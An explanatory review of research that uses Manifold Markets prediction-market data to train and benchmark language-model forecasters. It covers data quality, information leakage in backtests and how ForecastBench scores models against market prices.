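# Manifold Markets data in research on language-model forecasting

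## What Manifold's data contain and how good they are

Manifold is a prediction market website where people bet play money on questions written by other users. Traders buy YES or NO shares in a question such as "Will the SEC approve a bitcoin ETF before Jan 20 2025?", and each share on the correct side pays one unit of mana, the site's currency, once the question is resolved. If a YES share trades at 0.75, traders as a group put the chance of YES at about 75%. Researchers use these questions to train language models to forecast and to test their forecasts, because each question comes with a text, an answer and a dated series of human probabilities to compare with the model's.

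Manifold's users bet with mana, a currency they can't convert to cash. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana and sells more, on the theory that traders compete for prestige instead of money. Anyone can post a question on any subject, and the creator normally also enters its resolution, the recorded outcome. Creators may use their own judgement, which allows questions like "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?", and moderators overrule them only in exceptional circumstances. Creators can also resolve a question to a percentage between YES and NO, and staff or moderators can cancel a question as N/A and refund the bets. Studies that need yes-or-no outcomes have to exclude both kinds.

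### What a researcher can download

Researchers get the data mainly through Manifold's API, which lets a program read public records without an account. For each question, the API provides the text and description, topic tags, the dates of creation, closing and resolution, the outcome, the latest price, the amount traded and the number of people who bet. A separate request returns up to 1,000 bets at a time, each with its date and the price just before and just after it. Researchers can use these prices to reconstruct the question's price history and see the crowd's forecast on any past day.

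The record of a resolved question gives only the last price, which was often set after the outcome was in the news. For example, the question on whether Alexander Stubb would become president of Finland ended at 99.8%. To compare a model with the market fairly, researchers need an earlier price, taken from the bets. The closing date in the record is the creator's chosen date or the resolution date, whichever is earlier, so it doesn't show the original deadline if a question resolved early. Some questions also have a second version with cash prizes, and a sample that includes both versions counts the same event twice.

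Creators can also edit a question's text. On 28 November 2022 a user asked whether Portugal would eliminate its opponent in the round of 16 of the football World Cup. Four days later the title changed to name the opponent, Switzerland, and the downloaded record has the later title. A model given this title with a November date learns who the opponent was, which no trader knew in November. Such leaks do the most harm in backtests, which test a model on resolved questions but allow it only information from before the outcome. Backtests rely on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data are supposed to contain nothing.

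Researchers can download ready-made copies of Manifold's data instead of making many separate requests for it. In late 2024, Manifold offered bulk files of every question and bet since December 2021, last updated on 6 July 2024. Other people have posted tables of Manifold questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. One of these tables covers yes/no questions up to about mid-2024, with zero to roughly 2,160 traders each. It contains final prices but no individual bets, so researchers can't reconstruct a price history from it alone.

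Manifold's late-2024 documentation invited people to use the interface for any purpose, but Manifold now requires a data licence to train AI models on the data for commercial purposes. It still permits academic research, personal projects and other non-commercial use, so a university group can train a forecaster on the data without a licence. It also bans scraping the site instead of using the interface. In its privacy policy, Manifold (2026) reserves the right to license or sell public trades, questions and comments as research datasets. Public benchmarks republish the questions, which Manifold's summary of permitted uses does not mention, so anyone building one would be wise to get explicit permission.

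### How bets set the price

A new bet first meets any limit orders, which are standing offers from other users to trade at a fixed price. Whatever remains trades against an automated pool of shares. If the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, its rule is to keep

y^p · n^(1−p) = k

constant, where p is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Suppose someone bets 10 mana on YES. The pool creates 10 new YES shares and 10 new NO shares, which is safe because a pair of one YES and one NO always pays exactly one mana. The NO shares stay in the pool, and the trader takes out YES shares until the left-hand side is back at k. For a very small bet, the cost of each YES share works out as

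price = p·n / (p·n + (1 − p)·y)

Buying YES leaves more NO shares and fewer YES shares in the pool, so the price rises. When the pool holds equal numbers of YES and NO shares, the price is p.

Take the question "Will Joe Rogan interview a guest about Georgism in 2022?" (Georgism is a movement for taxing the value of land). Its final record has y = 996.05, n = 103.74 and p = 0.2387:

p·n = 0.2387 × 103.74 = 24.76
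(1 − p)·y = 0.7613 × 996.05 = 758.3
price = 24.76 / (24.76 + 758.3) = 0.0316

Traders gave it about a 3% chance, and it resolved NO. Under the same rule, leaving aside fees and limit orders, a bet of 10 mana on YES would have raised the price to 4.6%, and a bet of 100 mana, a tenth of what every new account gets for free, would have raised it to about 36%. Although fifty people had traded on this question, its liquidity, the amount one can bet before the price moves appreciably, was low. The market price on a question like this may be little more than the opinion of whoever bet last.

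After resolution, anyone can grade the price, or a model's forecast, with the Brier score. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, define it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. For a forecast of 80%:

the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

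### Which questions are worth using

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, counted between 1,000 and 6,000 resolved Manifold questions a month in the second half of 2024. More than half of each month's questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. Some were purely personal, such as "Will I lift weights today?", which reading the news would not help a model forecast.

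The common remedy is to require a minimum number of traders, as Halawi and colleagues did in their 2024 backtests, or a minimum of trading activity, as ForecastBench does. This removes many personal questions, such as whether a user will go to the gym, because strangers have little reason to bet on them. But questions take time to attract traders. In October 2023 a user asked whether Jim Jordan would get more votes on the second ballot for Speaker of the US House than on the first. The question was clear, public and easy to check, but it resolved within a day with only six traders, so a minimum of 12 would have excluded it. Paleka and colleagues found that filters of this kind discard many reasonable questions, and systematically discard short-lived ones. The remaining questions favour popular subjects and longer horizons, so a model's score on them may not carry over to next week's events.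 Reading the text of each question, with a language model if necessary, is a more direct way to remove the personal ones.

Letting creators resolve their own questions adds a different kind of noise. One creator asked whether a breakaway would win stage 17 of the 2023 Vuelta a España, a cycling race. The creator wrote that "breakaway" was impossible to define and that the resolution would probably follow the market consensus, provided it matched the creator's own judgement. In such cases, the market price helps determine the outcome that researchers later use to score that price.

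Wrongly recorded outcomes also change which forecasts score best. Paleka and colleagues analyzed a simple case with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome. They assumed that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a fraction η of the recorded outcomes is flipped at random. A forecaster who knows every true probability then scores better by never forecasting below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that amount. If 5% of outcomes are wrong, the lower limit is about 9%, and a model that correctly forecasts a 2% chance would on average score worse than one that raises its forecast to 9%.

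### How accurate the prices are

Manifold has told visitors to question pages, such as *Will Major Copyright Reforms Affecting AI-Generated Works Be Enacted by 2026?*, that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. This is a claim about calibration, meaning whether events priced at 30%, for example, happen about 30% of the time.

A 2026 forum post, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, reports a larger bias in prices when questions are young. Its author collected resolved yes/no questions through Manifold's API, leaving out N/A resolutions. Dropping questions that lasted less than 7 days or drew fewer than 3 traders then removed about a third of them. Three days after a question opened, the price overestimated the chance of YES by about 8 percentage points on average. The bias fell to about 6 points halfway through a question's life and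 1 point three days before resolution.

The author could not explain the early bias, but part of it may arise because early prices cluster around 50%, while only about 36% of Manifold questions resolve YES. If a question opens near 50% and attracts few bets, its price will tend to be too high.

Accuracy improved as a question's total trading volume rose from 100 to 10,000 mana, with most of the gain coming by 1,000. Beyond 10,000 it stopped improving, and for the two earlier snapshots it got worse. The author first suspected that hard-to-predict events such as elections were the cause, but prices on election questions were comparatively good. A commenter suggested that entertaining questions attract more bets and are also less predictable, but nobody has checked this.

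Raw Brier scores are hard to compare between subjects, because it is easy to score well on a subject where nearly every question resolves NO. The post therefore also uses a skill score, 1 − Brier/(b(1 − b)), where b is the share of a group's questions that resolved YES. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who always predicts b gets 0.

| Topic tag | Questions | Resolved YES | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
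|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| Sports | 3,412 | 41.3% | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 |
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Personal goals | 1,719 | 45.6% | 0.055 | 0.169 | 0.433 |
| New Year's resolutions 2024 | 6,082 | 16.3% | −0.277 | 0.144 | 0.746 |

Answering 16% to every question with the tag in the last row would have comfortably beaten the early market price, and that tag is nearly as large as US politics. A model could do the same having learned only that people break their resolutions, which matters for any claim that a model beats the crowd. The crowd is harder to beat on politics, and on every topic it is harder to beat late than early. For questions that resolve about a year after they open, the price in the first few days carried almost no information beyond the base rate.

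A reader of the post pointed out a flaw in these figures. The filters select questions by how many traders they eventually attracted and when they resolved, neither of which was known at the time of the forecast. Filtering by resolution date could well inflate the early bias. "Will X happen by December?" can resolve YES the day X happens, but usually has to wait until December to resolve NO. Dropping every question that ended within a week would then remove more YES outcomes than NO outcomes and make the remaining early prices look too high. The author tried to filter on the planned closing date instead, but found that Manifold overwrites it, and said the post would return to draft. The 8-point figure is therefore best treated as provisional.

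An older study compared Manifold with Metaculus, a forecasting site where users state probabilities instead of betting and the site combines them. A Metaculus employee took 64 resolved yes/no questions that a bot account had copied from Metaculus to Manifold, and averaged each site's Brier score over the period when both versions were open. Metaculus did better, scoring 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, and was ahead on 48 of the 64 questions. The sample was not random, because the bot's operator picked questions by personal preference, with a strong lean towards the war in Ukraine and the interests of the effective altruism movement. Forecasts about the same war also tend to be right or wrong together. All the questions had started on Metaculus, where they drew many more forecasters. The comparison is decent evidence that Manifold's forecasts on thinly traded copies of Metaculus questions were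 worse than Metaculus's own, but much weaker evidence about the questions that Manifold's users wrote themselves and traded heavily.

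## Tests on questions that had already resolved

A backtest gives results in days, while forecasts on open questions can take months to score. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a backtest to compare a system built on GPT-4 with the crowd forecasts of five platforms. Its models are long out of date, but later researchers borrowed its filters and training method, and Paleka and colleagues used it as an example in their criticism of backtests.

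### The questions and the simulated dates

Manifold supplied 24,284 of the 48,754 questions the researchers collected. The rest came from Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money, and from Metaculus and two similar forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and INFER. GPT-3.5 flagged questions that were personal or badly defined, such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?". The researchers then removed by hand the bad questions it had missed, along with questions with few forecasts or little trading.

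They split the remaining questions at 1 June 2023, a date after the stated knowledge cutoffs of the models in their system. Questions that had resolved before that date were used for training and validation (choosing the system's settings), and questions that opened after it were used for testing. They discarded questions that opened before the date and resolved after it. This left 3,762 training questions, 840 validation questions and 914 test questions, of which Manifold supplied 1,258, 170 and 297 respectively. Manifold's share fell from half of the raw data to about a third of the final set.

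The system forecast each test question on up to five simulated dates. If a question was open for D days, date number k fell

(D − 1)^(k/5)

days after it opened. For a question open for 70 days, about the average, that means roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. On each date the system could search only for news published since the question opened and up to that day. The researchers compared its forecast with the crowd forecast at the time, which on Manifold was the market price. They skipped dates after a question had resolved, and averaged the Brier scores over dates and then over questions.

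### How the system worked

GPT-4 first wrote search queries, some of them about sub-questions, such as campaign finances for a question about an election. The system sent these to two news services. GPT-3.5 rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6 based on the title and the first 250 words, and the system discarded anything rated 3 or lower. GPT-3.5 then summarized the remaining articles, and GPT-4 received the 15 most relevant summaries. Its instructions were to restate the question, argue for NO and for YES, weigh the arguments, give a first probability, check it for overconfidence or underconfidence, and give a final one.

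The system produced six forecasts in this way. Three came from standard GPT-4 with three different prompts, and three from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further on forecasting. The final answer was an average of the six, with half the usual weight on the forecast furthest from the median.

The further training relied on crowd forecasts, Manifold prices among them. The researchers made 16 attempts at each training question and date, varying the articles, the prompt and the model. They kept an attempt only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd and its probability was within 0.15 of the crowd's. They then set the target probability to the average of the two. Suppose the market price was 60% and the question resolved YES, so that the crowd scored 0.16:

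an attempt of 55% scores 0.2025: dropped, worse than the crowd
an attempt of 70% scores 0.09: kept, with a target of 65%
an attempt of 80% scores 0.04: dropped, too far from the crowd

The limit and the averaging were meant to prevent overconfidence, because an overconfident forecast can beat the crowd by luck. They also kept every target within 0.075 of the crowd forecast. The model never saw the price when it made a forecast, but it was trained to reason towards a forecast near the price, shifted slightly towards the outcome. Half of any error in the price also carried over into the target, which matters for thinly traded Manifold questions.

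Of 73,632 attempts, 13,253 passed, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent of these to save money. The training helped less than the news did. Without the training, the system's Brier score on the test questions worsened from 0.179 to 0.186, and without either the training or the news, it worsened to 0.206.

### How close it came to the crowd

The crowd did better overall, scoring 0.149 on the same questions. Excluding INFER, which had only four test questions, the gap between the system and the crowd was smallest on Manifold.

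| Platform | Test questions | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 275 | 0.134 | 0.104 | 0.030 |
| Good Judgment Open | 38 | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.036 |
| INFER | 4 | 0.247 | 0.310 | −0.063 |
| Polymarket | 300 | 0.172 | 0.127 | 0.045 |
| Manifold | 297 | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.019 |
| All | 914 | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.030 |

It is tempting to conclude that Manifold's crowd is easier to match. The scores can't establish that. If an event has a true chance p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

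p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the same for every forecaster and is largest for events near 50%. The second is the forecaster's own error. Manifold's crowd scored 0.200 and Metaculus's scored 0.104. Manifold's score may be worse because its prices were further from the true probabilities or because its questions were closer to 50%. Either would also narrow the gap between the system and the crowd, because a weaker crowd is easier to match and a system that hedges is seldom far wrong on questions near 50%.

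This system did hedge. On the last simulated date for a question about whether Kevin McCarthy would resign from the US House by 30 November 2023, the crowd's forecast was 1% and the system's was 20%. He did not resign by the deadline, so the system scored 0.04 and the crowd 0.0001.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the system's forecasts on questions that both sites had asked. The crowd's score clearly depends a good deal on the choice of questions and dates, since the same crowd scored 0.155 across all the yes/no Manifold questions in the raw data, averaged over their whole price histories.

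Halawi and colleagues also used the validation questions to choose three conditions under which the system might beat the crowd: the crowd forecast was between 30% and 70%, the forecast date was one of the first three, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of test forecasts that met all three, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. The difference is small, and both scores are close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The reported standard errors are 0.005 and 0.004, and the researchers warn that these are probably too small because the forecasts are not independent. When the crowd forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system's lead was also smaller on the test questions (0.238 against 0.240) than on the validation questions (0.199 against 0.246).

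A weighted average of the two forecasts, with four times as much weight on the crowd, scored 0.146 on the full test, better than the crowd's 0.149. This suggests the system's forecasts contained a little information that the crowd's lacked, though adding them to the crowd's forecasts helped very little.

### Leakage and shortcuts

All of these comparisons assume that the system had no information from after the simulated date. Paleka and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this, including logical leakage, where knowing that a question has resolved gives away the answer. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can appear in a set of questions resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was YES. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had resolved early in this way.

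If those questions were otherwise typical and the system got every one exactly right, its overall score would improve by about 0.038 × 0.179 = 0.007. That is small compared with the 0.030 by which it trailed the crowd, but it equals the system's lead in the selective test.

It is unclear whether the system used such clues. Its prompts gave the simulated date as today's date, with no indication that the question had since resolved. But the model could have learned the pattern in training, because every training question had resolved by June 2023, and those with distant deadlines would mostly have been ones where the event happened.

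Manifold's closing dates may have made this worse. Halawi and colleagues based their simulated dates on when a question was due to close, because dates based on when it resolved would have hinted at the answer. But when a question resolves early, Manifold records the resolution date as the closing date. One of the study's sample questions, from an unnamed platform, asks whether Donald Trump would issue another NFT collection before the 2024 presidential election. It resolved YES on 12 December 2023, and the dataset lists that day as its closing date. The main prompt included the closing date, so a model could have inferred the answer from the question closing eleven months before its deadline. Neither group counted how many Manifold questions had this problem.

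Date-limited searches can also leak information from after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and allowed only results from before October 2024. The search engine returned a page dated January that mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Even correctly dated results can reflect later events, because today's search engine chooses and ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

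As a precaution, Halawi and colleagues chose news services that accept date ranges. Their system also read web pages linked in a question's background only if they came from an approved news site and were dated within the range. This would catch most openly misdated pages, but it does not address ranking.

A model may also know about events after its stated knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o's stated cutoff is October 2023, but when told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Paleka and colleagues concede that it might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or using only events after the model's release. The release date is a firm limit as long as the developer doesn't later change the model or its built-in instructions.

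The main GPT-4 model in the 2024 system had a stated training cutoff of April 2023 and was released that November, in the middle of the test period. To check for leakage, Halawi and colleagues tested this model and the GPT-3.5 model that handled the articles with questions on 20 major events from the summer of 2023. Both models either replied that they did not know or gave made-up answers. The GPT-4 model correctly answered all 20 control questions about events from before its cutoff. This is good evidence against widespread leakage, but 20 questions can't rule out leakage of some events, because a model able to answer one such question in ten would still have a 12% chance of missing all 20. Direct questions may also fail to reveal information a model has learned, as the GPT-4o example suggests.

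A stronger check is to run the models on the test questions without search. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports such a test for newer models on Polymarket questions. On the 110 questions that resolved soonest, the models without search did about as well as a forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved YES. Models that remembered the outcomes should have done much better.

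Paleka and colleagues also tested how well the wording of a question predicts its outcome. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer YES or NO from the question text alone, and tested it on later questions. They balanced the data so that always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 59% of the time on Manifold questions and 55% on Metaculus questions.

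They regard this as a shortcut rather than forecasting. That seems a little harsh, since some patterns in wording may reflect base rates that a human forecaster would also use. The effect is also modest. Someone who gave the favoured answer 59% every time, and was right 59% of the time, would have a Brier score of 0.242. Even so, beating 50% on Manifold questions is weak evidence that a model understands current events.

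Paleka and colleagues do not claim to show that fixing these flaws would lower the reported scores. Nobody has rerun the 2024 test without the early-resolving questions and with a sealed archive of news, so the size of any advantage from leakage is unknown.

### Later backtests

Hsieh, Fu and Chen tested their system only on Manifold questions in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024). They took 201 questions that resolved between 16 April and 15 May 2024 and recorded the market prices on 15 April. In their system, one GPT-4o agent planned the work and assigned tasks to other agents, which could search Google or run calculations in Python. The median of three runs scored 0.169, compared with 0.172 for the market price and 0.177 for the 2024 system's method rerun with GPT-4o.

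The lead over the market is far too small to count as a win, so the result is better read as a rough tie with Manifold's prices. If one 80% forecast had turned out wrong instead of right, the average score over the 201 questions would have risen by 0.003, erasing the lead. A single run, without the median, scored 0.180, which was worse than the market. There is also some risk of leakage, because the researchers relied on Google's date limits and describe checking GPT-4o's knowledge with just one question, about the Governor-General of Australia.

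Logical leakage, at least, has a simple remedy, which two of the critics had already used in an earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). The study included only Metaculus and Manifold questions that were due to resolve, and did resolve, between 1 May and 15 August 2024. These criteria exclude a question about 2036 even if it has already resolved. For Manifold questions, researchers may have to take the original deadline from the question's text.

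The researchers used the 242 questions that passed their quality checks to test whether models that contradict themselves less also forecast better. For example, a model that gives event A a 50% chance, and gives B a 60% chance if A happens, should give 30% to both happening. Across the models tested, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. For other rules, the correlation was much weaker, as low as 0.14. Part of the link may exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

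In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) tested whether news helps language models forecast. They began with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, covering January to July 2025, and filtered out questions like "Daily coinflip", which left 392. They gave 150 of these to four models, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. With news, GPT-5 improved from 94 correct answers to 99. The other three got worse: GPT-4.1 fell from 99 to 94, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 95 to 92 and DeepSeek-R1 from 94 to 88.

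These differences are small enough to be due to chance. One model was asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. After reading news articles, it mistook MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show. The search service also returned articles published after the date limit, and the researchers had to remove them.

The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its counts of correct answers. For GPT-4.1 on geopolitics without news, Karkar and Chopra report 88% correct and a Brier score of 0.40. These figures are incompatible if a YES answer means a probability of at least 50% and a NO answer means 50% or less. The 22 correct answers could then add at most 0.25 each and the three wrong ones at most 1 each, for a maximum average of 0.34. The prompt asked for an answer and a "confidence", so the model probably sometimes gave its confidence in NO, and the scoring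 treated it as the probability of YES.

### Training on outcomes instead of prices

Manifold questions have been less successful as training data when the outcome is the only signal. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved Manifold and Metaculus questions, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. They could look up Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast date. The training method, GRPO, has a model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score better than the group's average.

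Levy blames noise in the outcomes. If an event with a 30% chance happens, training rewards the answer closest to 100%, although 30% was correct. A market price is a less noisy target. When Levy trained small models on Polymarket prices instead, they came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that they learned to imitate the market, but not that they predicted events better. The 2024 method of averaging a successful forecast with the crowd's is a compromise between training on outcomes and training on crowd forecasts.

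The failure may reflect the training more than Manifold's questions. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that GRPO's usual way of scaling rewards harms calibration and that this weakens the results from training on outcomes. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used GRPO successfully to train on outcomes. They used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and a larger model that searched the web during training, and its calibration improved by 30–40%. Other researchers have stopped relying on prediction markets for training questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes generating questions in bulk from daily news.

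## Live benchmarks on questions still open

Live benchmarks avoid the leakage of backtests by asking about events that haven't happened yet. The outcome can't be in a model's training data or in a search result, and a question's presence in the test gives no hint of how it will resolve. The drawback is the wait for results. An open Manifold question may already be decided, though, because the answer can be in the news for days before the question's creator enters it. A model with web search could find the answer in that time, but so could the traders who set the price.

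ForecastBench is a live benchmark that takes some of its questions from Manifold. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it to compare language models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments.

### How a Manifold question enters the benchmark

Every night a program imports new questions, prices and resolutions into ForecastBench's question bank. The bank had nine sources at its launch in 2024, according to Karger and colleagues. Four were the crowd-forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other five were databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict, from which the program generates questions using templates. ForecastBench calls the two types "market questions" and "dataset questions".

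The program skips thinly traded platform questions. GPT-4o-mini then sorts the rest by subject and removes poor ones. At launch it removed 33 of Manifold's 405 questions, one of Polymarket's 915 and none of Metaculus's 722, so some actively traded Manifold questions are evidently still poor.

Every two weeks the program draws a question set from the bank. The launch version drew equally from nine sources, so Manifold supplied about 11% of the set, though its 405 questions were 6% of the 6,435 in the bank. Manifold counted for about an eighth of the overall score, because market and dataset questions each count for half and Manifold was one of four market platforms.

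The program was also designed to draw equal numbers of questions from each subject within each source. After filtering, Manifold had 66 questions on science and technology, 65 on sports, 16 on politics and 151 that fitted no named subject. With equal numbers drawn from each, a politics question would be about nine times as likely to be chosen as one of those 151. A model's score on this sample is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a typical Manifold question.

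A round now has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, and the market questions still come from the same four platforms. If they are still split equally among the platforms, about 60 come from Manifold. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, quotes a Manifold question from September 2025: "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?"

When the program draws a Manifold question, it records that day's market price as the freeze value. Ten days later, it publishes the question set at midnight UTC, and teams have until the end of that day to submit forecasts, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. A model gives each market question one probability of resolving YES.

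### How the launch version scored forecasts

A question about 2030 may take years to resolve, so the launch version scored forecasts on open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. It replaced that score with an ordinary Brier score once each question resolved.

Suppose the market price is 0.30. Model A copies it and model B says 0.60. If the price then moves to 0.40, the scores are:

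A: (0.30 − 0.40)² = 0.01
B: (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.04

If the question later resolves YES, they become:

A: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
B: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

While a question is open, a model whose forecast is closer to the crowd's looks better. A model that is right when the crowd is wrong gets no credit until the market price moves towards its forecast or the question resolves.

Scores on open questions also tend to be lower than true Brier scores. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 50% probability will score 0.25 whichever way it resolves, but may score close to zero against a market price that is also about 50%. The launch results mix both kinds of score, so they aren't comparable with the Brier scores in the 2024 backtest.

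### The launch results

For the first human comparison, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered questions from a set of 200 in July 2024. ForecastBench used each group's median forecast. These are the scores on the 76 market questions in the comparison, with the four platforms pooled:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.074 |
| Public | 0.089 |
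| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the freeze value | 0.107 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the freeze value | 0.133 |

Both Claude runs used the same prompt, adapted from the 2024 system's prompt. The model scored 0.138 on dataset questions in both runs, so all of its improvement came from market questions, where the freeze value was the crowd's forecast. Adding news articles as well slightly worsened its market score, to 0.112.

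These models are long out of date, but the gap between the two Claude runs shows how much a score on market questions can depend on access to the market price. The superforecasters had access to it too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's public data, quotes one who wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed about right.

### Copying the price

In their 2025 critique, Paleka and colleagues objected that a model can score well by repeating human forecasts. One of their examples is a Manifold question about the Mathematical Olympiad. Manifold's prices are public, so a model with web search could copy the current price and score about as well as the traders without having any forecasting ability. Paleka and colleagues proposed measuring a model's edge over the market price instead.

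ForecastBench's own results soon included a clear example of copying. In October 2025 the best language model on its leaderboard was GPT-4.5, which had received the freeze values. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those values. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. They concluded that one could learn little about the model's underlying ability from its market score.

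ForecastBench let models use the market price. At launch, if a model skipped a market question, ForecastBench filled in the crowd forecast from the due date. Karger and colleagues conceded that some might find this too generous, but they didn't want teams to gain an advantage by collecting prices from the platforms themselves. Withholding the price from a system with web access would not work for long, since the system could find the market on its own.

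The institute has since split the results into two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tests models without market prices or tools, and the tournament leaderboard allows any method, including looking up the price. Dominus reports that the institute plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, which would remove its main test of how well models forecast without the crowd's help. However, the baseline models also lack access to news, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a modern system with search could forecast without market prices.

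### Measuring the edge over the price

The tournament leaderboard now scores market questions in much the way Paleka and colleagues proposed. It takes a forecaster's Brier score on each question and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative result means the forecaster beat the price. If the price in the earlier example was still 0.30 on the due date, the adjusted scores would be:

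if YES: A = 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, and B = 0.16 − 0.49 = −0.33
if NO: A = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, and B = 0.36 − 0.09 = +0.27

Copying the market price now scores zero. B scores above zero on average only if the true chance of YES is above 45%, halfway between its forecast and the price.

To get the published figure, ForecastBench adds back the average Brier score of the market price across all questions and converts the sum to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

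(1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always predicts 50% scores 50. In August 2026 the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173 and the market's average was 0.0769. These sum to 0.0596, so the superforecasters' index was (1 − √0.0596) × 100 = 75.6.

The index does not show the zero point that makes the adjusted score useful. Dominus calculated that copying the due-date price would have scored 72.3 in August, and copying the ten-day-old freeze value 70.9. Three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no better than copying the freeze value would have. ForecastBench's basic models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price, the median model would have scored higher by submitting it unchanged.

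Dominus also tested 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the due-date price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, a system from the forecasting company Cassi AI beat the price by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354).

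Dominus justifies leaving out the correction for these two on the grounds that other people had already singled them out. That reason holds for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but it is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it had done well on largely the same data. Cassi's lead over the market price is promising, but forecasts on new questions would test it much better.

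A model's forecasts can also contain information that the market price lacks and still be less accurate than the price, as was apparently the case for the 2024 system of Halawi and colleagues. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) looked for such information in 25 ForecastBench rounds. It found almost none in the leading models' forecasts, and no increase as models grew, while the superforecasters added over ten times as much in the one round with published human forecasts. The preprint dates from June 2026, just before Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters on market questions.

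The adjusted score no longer seems to count open questions, since Dominus could reproduce the superforecasters' published market score from their 57 resolved questions alone. This is a weakness because, on questions with a deadline, YES outcomes tend to come in before NO outcomes. Until the deadline, the scores will include a larger share of the cases in which a forecaster like B gained by going above the market price than of those in which it lost. The launch version reduced this problem by using current prices for open questions, but that also rewarded agreement with the crowd.

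### The standing in late 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading AI system, Cassi's, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in overall accuracy, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In Dominus's August figures, it scored 76.6 on those questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

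The progress was faster than the institute had expected. In October 2025, its trend line implied that the best models would match superforecasters in November 2026. In March 2026, superforecasters still led the best models overall, 70.6 to 67.9.

The finding of parity is based on tests that did not detect a difference. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The xAI and Google DeepMind entries had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. With so few resolved human forecasts on market questions, the tests could easily miss a moderate real difference in either direction.

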